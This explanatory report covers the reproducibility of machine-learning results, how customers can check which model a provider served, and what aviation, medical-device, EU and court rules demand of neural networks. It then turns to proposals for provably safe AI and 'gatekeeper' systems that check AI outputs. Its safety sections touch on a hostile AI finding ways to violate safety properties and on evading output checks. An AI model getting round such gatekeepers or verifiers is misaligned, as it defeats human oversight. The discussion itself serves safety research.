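Results vary widely elsewhere. The February 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026) cites a reproducibility rate of over 90% for Nix, a collection of more than 80,000 packages. It also summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 projects that use Docker, a tool for packaging a program with everything it needs. Only 56% of the projects produced a package, and only 2.7% of those packages came out identical when Solarin rebuilt them without changing the configuration. After configuration changes, 78.7% still did not come out identical.

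Builds can differ for trivial reasons. A developer found that a new version of a Linux clock program no longer built identically because its sound files received different serial numbers, and fixed this by switching to another audio converter. Most programs also take minutes or hours to rebuild on one computer, while repeating a large training run takes a data centre and weeks of work. Conventional software is therefore easier to reproduce, though many of its developers don't take advantage of this. A reproducible build also doesn't show that the source is free of bugs. For example, an identical rebuild of PHP before October 2026 would have included its security flaws.

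### When other researchers repeat a result

Attempts to reproduce a published score often fail for mundane reasons. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun a comparison of methods for certifying that networks are robust. The original researchers had released a toolkit for this purpose, but it needed old versions of Python and other software that were no longer in the usual repositories, and it could not use the team's new graphics card. The team found an older computer with the same card as in the original study, but the program ran out of memory. They eventually got 16 tests to run, more or less, but never reproduced the main accuracy figures they wanted to check.

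They compared five scores from one of these tests with the published ones. One matched exactly, two were within a percentage point, and the other two were 78% instead of 83.27% and 28% instead of 35.87%. Each rerun log covers only 200 images, so chance could explain several points of these differences if the original study used other images. Most of the obstacles had little to do with neural networks, and a ten-year-old tax program might be just as difficult to run. The organisers of the verification competition avoid many such problems by checking counterexamples in a fixed reference environment.

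AI agents can now take over some of this work. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports what it cost to have them try to reproduce machine-learning papers, with 1,029 scored tasks in all. A full round of attempts cost $3,480 in fees with Anthropic's Opus 5 and $392 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, not counting GPU time. Fees were 17% to 24% lower across the four models tested when the agents received materials designed for reproduction. At these prices, a journal or regulator could afford to have agents rerun many more results than human reviewers could.

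A score can be reproducible and still misleading. One common cause is data leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data. Suppose a developer randomly divides retinal photographs into training and test sets, and for a quarter of the test photographs, the training set contains a photograph of the same person's other eye. If the network gets all of those right but only 80% of the rest, its score is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%. Anyone who reruns the developer's code will also get 85%, but a hospital with new patients should expect 80%.

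To find leakage, researchers have to check how the developer divided the data or test the network on new people. New data can also reveal other problems. When the German diabetes hospital used IDx-DR, the system produced results for far fewer patients than in the US trial, and rerunning it on the trial's images could not have revealed this.

### Checking which model gave an answer

Customers who use a language model over the internet cannot see which model produces the answers, so a provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. After a harmful answer, the provider and the customer may also disagree about whether the model produced it.

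The simplest check is to run the stated model again. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the provider uses batch-invariant operations on fixed hardware and software, one rerun is enough, because the results must match exactly. The checker can rerun just a random sample of the answers. By the rule of three, if 300 sampled answers all match, the checker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the provider's answers would fail the check.

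Many providers use several types of GPU and their own software, so even an honest provider's output may not exactly match the checker's. The checker then has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest provider could try to substitute a version of the model that is slightly cheaper to run and whose outputs stay within that tolerance. Rerunning a model also requires its weights. If the developer keeps them secret, only the developer and auditors it trusts can do the check.

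A cryptographic proof of the computation would solve this problem. The developer first publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies, with each answer, a proof that the network with those weights produced that answer from the given prompt. Customers can check the proof without rerunning the network or learning the weights.

The drawback is that the developer needs far more computation to produce such a proof than to run the network. Most systems of this kind also work with whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so the developer has to convert the network first. The proof then applies to the converted version, which may occasionally give a different answer than the original. The February report from Reproducible Builds describes how Ron and Monperrus have used the same idea for conventional software. They run a compiler inside a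 system that outputs the finished program together with a proof that it came from the stated source code.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. An engineer who can reproduce a fault can change one thing at a time until the fault disappears. If a hospital has kept the image, the version of the network and its settings, an independent expert can confirm what the software reported about a patient, even years later, and the maker cannot blame a random glitch. An audit like the one for OPEN-1B can also establish which data a developer used.

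Repeatability doesn't make an answer correct, and it can hide how close a decision was. After Thinking Machines Lab's fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman matched, but the model's scores for "Queens" and "New York City" were still nearly tied. Likewise, a deterministic eye-scan network will report "no disease" every time for an image that scores just below the cut-off, so a doctor who reruns the image to be sure learns nothing from getting the same result.

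## What aviation, medical and legal rules require

Most of the main European and US rules for aircraft, medical devices and court evidence rely on accuracy tests and on records of how the developer built the system. None requires a proof that a neural network gives the right answers. Whether a network faces stricter demands than conventional software for the same job varies by field.

### Why the usual aviation evidence says little about weights

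Under DO-178C, makers of aircraft software link every requirement to code and show that their tests exercise the code. Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to find the runway in camera pictures, and one requirement is that it work in rain. In conventional software, an auditor could look for the lines that deal with rain. In a network, nearly every weight contributes to the result for nearly every picture, so the manufacturer would have to link every requirement, including the one about rain, to all the weights. An auditor would learn nothing from these links, even though they were complete, because they would be the same for every requirement.

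Structural coverage is even less informative. The code that runs a typical ReLU network consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and its main decision is whether a sum is negative. Processing a single photograph can execute every statement, and it will make that decision come out both ways because some sums will be negative and others positive. Since the decision has only one condition, this would satisfy even the coverage rule for level A, the strictest level. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage with the same photograph, even though it could not find a runway.

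The US standards organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a new standard to fill this gap. Their presentation to US regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that existing rules assume people design software for other people to read and audit. In machine learning, the training process produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs.

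### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its own approach learning assurance. The developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network will perform well enough on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

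1. **Requirements.** The developer states what the network must do, how often it may fail and under which operating conditions, such as distances, weather and light.
2. **Data management.** It collects and labels examples, checks that they cover those conditions, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** It chooses the network's layers, measure of error and training software, and justifies these choices.
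4. **Training.** It trains candidate networks and uses the tuning set to choose between them.
5. **Learning process verification.** It measures the chosen network's accuracy on the test set and examines its robustness.
6. **Implementation.** It converts the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's hardware, often with less precise numbers.
7. **Verification of the converted network.** It checks on that hardware that the conversion has not spoiled the network's accuracy or robustness.
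8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** People other than the original developers check the data sets and the training records again.
9. **Requirements verification.** The developer tests the finished component against the requirements from the first step.

This process restores some traceability by linking requirements to data instead of code. For example, an auditor can check whether the training and test sets contain enough approaches in rain, and how often the network failed on them. The seventh step also addresses a weakness of most robustness proofs, which apply to an idealized network rather than the one deployed.

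Formal methods are used mainly in the fifth and seventh steps, as one way to show robustness. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried them on a network that predicts how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They checked, for example, that a small change in the sensor readings changes the prediction only slightly. The developer still has to show with test data that the predictions are accurate.

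Regulators also have not settled how much evidence each step needs. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn its guidance into formal specifications. The US is no further ahead. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a research report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

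### ED-324/ARP6983 is late and limited

The joint standard has two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE and EUROCAE set up the committee in 2019. The first ballot on a draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside comments from August to mid-September of that year. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but missed the June date. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

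The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. A second edition is to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The first edition also stops at level C, which is for software whose failure would cause the crew serious problems but should endanger the aircraft less than failures at levels A and B. Developers of conventional software can qualify for level A by supplying more evidence, but the new standard offers no way to do this for a network, however good its test results.

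The committee justifies the limit by citing the uncertainty that comes with a new technology. This is a better reason than one EUROCAE gives on its page, that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is wrong for the networks covered by the first edition. Their weights are fixed, so they always give the same output for the same input if the order of the arithmetic is fixed too. In its own presentation, the committee treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or not.

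Aviation therefore demands more from a neural network than from other software. The code that does the arithmetic must still meet the ordinary software rules, and the developer must also document the data and training. Measured accuracy is the decisive evidence, because the presentation defines a trained model's safety as performance above set thresholds.

### US medical devices: the same routes for both kinds of software

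The FDA has no separate approval route for AI. The risk of a device and the existence of similar devices determine which of three routes its maker takes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one that is already legally on the market. This often requires no clinical trial.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no equivalent on the market. The FDA sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must also meet.
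- **Premarket approval.** Makers of the riskiest devices must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials.

The eye-scan system IDx-DR took the De Novo route in 2018. Makers of later systems have been able to use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with IDx-DR or one of its successors.

The federal regulation for this category, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires tests of sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. The maker must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. Repeatability studies like the one by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues serve this purpose. The FDA wants to know whether a patient would get a different result with another nurse or camera, but it does not ask for bit-identical outputs here. Makers of conventional measuring devices have to answer similar questions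 about variation.

A hand-written program that diagnosed the same disease might not fit this category, because the regulation defines the category by the use of an "adaptive algorithm". The FDA would probably still want the same clinical data, since the maker would make the same claim about patients. Review under the 510(k) route can also be lenient towards networks. Many of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues followed had no clinical performance study.

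Conventional software can more easily qualify for one exemption from US device regulation. Since 2016, the law has exempted some programs that give recommendations to doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that applies a published dosing guideline and displays the rule it used can qualify, but a network that recommends the same dose without a reason the doctor can check is less likely to. Neither would be exempt if it analysed medical images such as eye scans.

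### Approving updates in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their networks on new data. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. The law covers all kinds of devices, but the FDA's first final guidance on these plans, issued in December 2024, was specifically for AI.

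The plan has three parts. The maker first describes the changes, such as retraining an eye-scan network to accept pictures from a second camera. It then sets out a protocol covering the new data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan lets the maker release the retrained network without asking again, but only if the network passes the tests.

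A plan like this saves time and still requires testing, but the maker must not keep testing new versions until one passes. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore limits how often the maker can reuse the same test images.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties that don't apply to most conventional software. The strictest apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing loan applicants, choosing between job candidates or admitting students. Others are part of products that need outside certification under EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. For aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to aviation law.

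Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. In the instructions for use, the developer must state the accuracy and how it was measured. The Article also uses "robustness" more broadly than a mathematical proof does, requiring the system to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, if necessary with a backup. Developers must also guard, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and inputs designed to fool the system. A robustness proof could help show that a system meets some of these requirements, but the Act does not require one.

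The Act is more specific about records. The developer must write technical documentation of the system's design, training data and tests, and keep it for ten years. The system must automatically log events while it runs, and the developer must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. These logs help an investigator find out what happened, but the Act does not require them to be complete enough to reproduce the result.

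These duties have not yet taken effect. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as lending, and from August 2027 to regulated products. A 2026 amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

These duties apply only if a program counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The explanatory text at the start of the Act excludes programs that automatically follow rules defined solely by people. Suppose one bank assesses loan applicants with a network trained on past loans, and another uses a table of points that its staff wrote by hand. The developer of the network has to document the training data, declare the accuracy and provide logs. The second bank probably has none of these duties, even if its table wrongly rejects more people. Laws on discrimination and data protection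 still apply to both.

The Act also covers some systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded by hand, so its scope doesn't exactly follow the division between neural networks and conventional software. But a developer can often avoid the Act by writing simple, fixed rules, and nobody then has to show that those rules are accurate.

### The EU product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive treats neural networks and other software alike. Both count as products, although free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

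The directive does not require a company to produce evidence before selling a product, but if somebody sues, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

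In practice, the rule on complexity may help people harmed by a network more often than people harmed by conventional software, though a large, badly documented accounting system could also qualify. The AI Act also has an indirect effect, because courts presume a defect if a product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that ignored its duty to keep logs could therefore be at a disadvantage. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal for an AI liability directive.

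### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator assumes. The UK Government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

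The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there was no reason to think misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

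A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have worked correctly. The prosecution then has to prove that it did. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for a challenge as low in principle. But whoever runs the system usually has the evidence needed for a challenge.

This had disastrous consequences with Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. According to Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, over 900 people were convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug needed details of Horizon's faults, but the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the records. In 2019 a High Court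 judge found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

Elkington links the convictions to the repeal of section 69 and considers whether Parliament should bring it back. The section probably would not have stopped them. In 1993 the country's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly, and the Post Office could probably have found an employee to give similar evidence about Horizon. Access to the records of known errors would have been more useful to the defendants than a general assurance that the system worked.

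Horizon was conventional software whose code could in principle be read, but defendants were unable to obtain it. The presumption has a further problem for neural networks, because a face recognition network can do every calculation correctly and still identify the wrong person. A court that presumes the computer was working therefore has little reason to trust the match, and would need to know how often the network makes mistakes on similar pictures.

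### Reform in England and Wales

In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the government was considering changing the rules for evidence generated by software, including AI and accounting systems such as Horizon. The changes would not cover breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

In March 2026 members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, no reasonable challenge was possible, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, pointed to stricter rules in Germany. Citing a minister's letter, he said that systems there must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output,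 and that such rules had not brought criminal justice to a halt.

Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how people could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish described a similar dispute over Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting program. The first Capture case had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

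The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The concern is fair because a large share of prosecutions now involve some computer output. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft rules are meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and on statements produced by machines, so they would not by themselves end the presumption.

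The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), does not amend the part of the rules on hearsay. The change was therefore apparently still pending in late 2026, and the presumption still applied to both neural networks and conventional software.

### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the side that calls an expert to show the court that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert used an AI tool, this requirement also covers the tool.

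The gap concerns AI output presented without an expert. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The title of Bellin's paper indicates that his solution is hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee responsible for the federal rules thinks hearsay law probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

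In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) instead recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The committee voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The first draft applied the standards of Rule 702 to all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. According to Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom*, the draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

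Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought the courts did not yet have a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others answered that the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) produced a new draft that covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. It replaces the exemption for instruments with one for facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

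Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. A note to the draft lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
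- whether tests took place in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side has enough information about how and why the system works.

Reproducibility is only one factor, and the note does not mention mathematical proof. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the evidence. But the party offering it can still get it admitted by presenting both an expert who explains how the system was trained and studies that show few errors. A network that nobody fully understands could still provide evidence if its accuracy is well established, much as it can be approved as a medical device.

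The first draft would have treated a neural network and a conventional program alike if both drew the kind of conclusion an expert would draw. The second applies only to AI, which it defines, following a 2020 law, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A hand-written program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a suspect could arguably meet that definition. Lawyers would have good reason to dispute this, because the definition would decide whether the rule applied.

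The committee held the new draft back from comment so that it could first hear from technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether the rule is needed at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026), Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, after both houses of the legislature approved it by two-thirds majorities.

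### The answers by field

| Rules | Evidence required | Does a network face more than conventional software? |
|---|---|---|
| European aviation (learning assurance and draft ED-324) | Accuracy tests and detailed development records; proofs of robustness are optional | Yes. The developer must also document data and training, and the draft standard stops at level C |
| US medical devices | Accuracy, though not always in a clinical study; development records; repeatability where operators or equipment affect the result | Mostly no. Some software for doctors is exempt if they can check its reasoning, which favours conventional programs |
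| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Declared accuracy, robustness, technical documentation and logs | Yes, unless the conventional program also counts as AI |
| EU product liability directive | None before sale; records matter if somebody sues | No, although claimants may benefit from a network's complexity |
| Criminal courts in England and Wales | None, unless there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned | No |
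| US federal courts, if the redrafted Rule 707 takes effect | Normally an expert's explanation, supported by accuracy tests; records and reproducibility also count | Yes, but the definition of AI may include some conventional programs |

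## Whether mathematical proof should be required

None of these rules requires a proof, but some AI researchers think that rules for the most powerful systems should. They worry more about future AI that could design a virus or break into a power grid than about eye-scan networks. A failure rate that is acceptable in a screening test could be catastrophic in such a system.

### The demand for proof

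*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the strictest proposal, which is that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof of meeting a safety specification. Under this proposal, if a terrorist group tried to use AI to design a virus and spread it with drones, the design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without proofs of safety, and data centres would run only certified programs. AI could write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code, so people can inspect all of it.

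Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof should be required. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof must be possible to violate, and that a hostile AI may find out how. But a proof may exist that the developer has not yet found. The theorem also applies only to what the axioms describe, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

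Tegmark and Omohundro expect safety proofs for conventional code, not for large neural networks. They write that the programs people deploy "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. Developers would train a network to discover a method, then have AI extract the method and rewrite it as conventional code with a proof. They expect no loss of performance, since they think networks are special for how well they learn, not how well they run once trained. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model. Rewriting an eye-scan network as readable code would help people inspect it, but they would still have no definition of a diseased retina to prove the code against.

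### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. They would accept a neural network that nobody understands, as long as somebody can show that the network, or each of its outputs, is safe. This takes three parts:

| Part | What it must supply | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
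| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain | How quickly the car slows on a wet road, and how pedestrians might move |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | The probability of hitting a pedestrian stays below a set limit |
| Verifier | Evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | A proof that the car always brakes early enough |

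The properties in the annual verification competition need no world model because they concern only a network's inputs and outputs. Such a proof can show that a car's software outputs "brake", but proving that the car stops in time requires a world model. The model can handle uncertain behavior, such as a pedestrian's movements, by listing a range of possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them.

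Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. The grades for world models run from having no model, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read, and they consider only the top few grades of verifier to give a strong guarantee.

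### Certainty and bounded probability

Tegmark and Omohundro often write about certainty, arguing that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker result, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. In their scheme, a full proof is the special case in which this limit is zero, but only relative to the world model.

They give a simple formula for what happens if the world model might be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then

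P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the chance of an error at each step, is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To guarantee 99.9% over the same period, ε would have to be about 1 in 10 million. If engineers estimate ε by testing, they need about 30 million steps without an error, according to the rule of three. The guarantee then depends on a sample of real driving, as an ordinary accuracy test does, although the proof still rules out mistakes in the reasoning from the model to the car's behaviour.

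Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage from a wrong model. Operators could approve a system for a short period at a time, which keeps n small. They could also monitor whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and switch to a simpler backup system if it doesn't.

### Proofs are about symbols

Critics object that proofs apply only to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out certain failures from bugs in the onboard software. The guarantee did not cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to computers and programming. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure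 rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a related objection to the world model. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because developers who use one still have to convince others that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

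Hatfield-Dodds's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, which would have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what all human DNA does, and he jokes that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics make the same point by citing the limits of simulation. In 2022, University of Illinois researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

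Defenders complain that these critics attack a much broader guarantee than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among their easier goals, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs no simulation of the human body, because it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. The complaint is fair about this version, which engineers could plausibly build. But a list does not stop a new virus, which is the danger in Tegmark and Omohundro's terrorist scenario. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would use a world model of how molecules cause disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The critics' objection applies to that proposal, though an upper limit on risk is more modest than certainty.

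Dalrymple and colleagues give two main replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is right, and it is a good reason to build such models even when they fall short of a guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI could carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world were possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

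They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. This shows how much engineers gain from good models, but they use those models to estimate loads and then add a margin of safety, without proving that a particular bridge will stand.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verifiers cannot usefully handle a network's weights, because even a small language model has billions of them. This is a strong objection to proving things about the network itself, but it matters less for these two proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network, and Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a verifier to check its outputs instead.

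### The research programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple set it up to show that AI could do useful work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs.

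The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools that such models can use. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists cybersecurity as the new priority. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical software components and others to attack them.

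ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on software, where critics had always expected formal methods to work best, though ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not a failure to model the physical world. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, transport and medical devices later. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's revised plan, also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

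Ammann agrees with the critics on two practical points. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful human review. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it describes the system they have. For example, a proof about a DNA synthesiser's design is no use to a buyer whose machine differs from the design.

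Research on world models is still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of AI in which people can formally analyse learned models, and cites early results that suggest this is feasible. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way a system acts on its predictions.

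Tegmark and Omohundro were right about one important thing when they predicted in 2023 that AI might soon prove properties of programs far better and faster than people could. By late 2026, Claude had written 180 million lines of such proofs. The critics had mostly expected this progress, but they doubted that AI would do as much for modelling the world, and so far there has been no comparable progress there.

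### "Most software is unverified"

These proposals are aimed mainly at unusually dangerous systems. For everyday uses, defenders of neural networks point out that hardly any deployed software has a proof either. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most deployed software has no formal proof, and this includes much of the software in aircraft and medical devices.
2. People can reasonably accept much of this software.
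3. If people can reasonably accept one system without a proof, the lack of a proof is not enough by itself to reject another.
4. Therefore, the lack of a proof is not enough by itself to reject a neural network.

The first premise is well supported, though by expert judgement rather than a count. The third is close to a matter of logic, since rejecting every system without a proof would mean grounding most aircraft.

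The second premise needs the word "reasonably", because people sometimes accept software that doesn't deserve their trust. The Post Office accepted its Horizon accounting software for years, and people went to prison because of it. Acceptance is also becoming harder to justify as AI makes attacks easier. As *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* points out, most running software was never built to withstand the scrutiny that AI now makes possible. But the argument only requires that some software without a proof deserves people's trust, and the safety record of aircraft software shows that some does.

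The conclusion therefore holds, but it may not always. If AI makes proofs routine for conventional software, the first premise will become false. People could then reasonably expect a proof wherever someone can write a specification, and would have to decide what to expect where no one can.

The fact that other software is accepted without a proof does not show that anyone should accept a particular network. Regulators accept flight software without a proof because they have other evidence, such as code reviews and links from each requirement to the code, and much of this has no close equivalent for trained weights. A network may still deserve approval, but its developer has to provide evidence about that network.

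The argument can also fail because "verified" has more than one meaning. Boiten complains that nobody can adequately verify neural networks. If he means verification in the broad sense of ISO 9000, pointing out that most software lacks a mathematical proof doesn't answer him, because aircraft software has plenty of the objective evidence that ISO 9000 requires. Defenders would have to show that networks can have enough of this evidence too.

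### The same dispute in 1979 and 1988

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, restated it in their own words and used the result elsewhere. Even then, the proof can be wrong. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for Heawood to find the fatal flaw.

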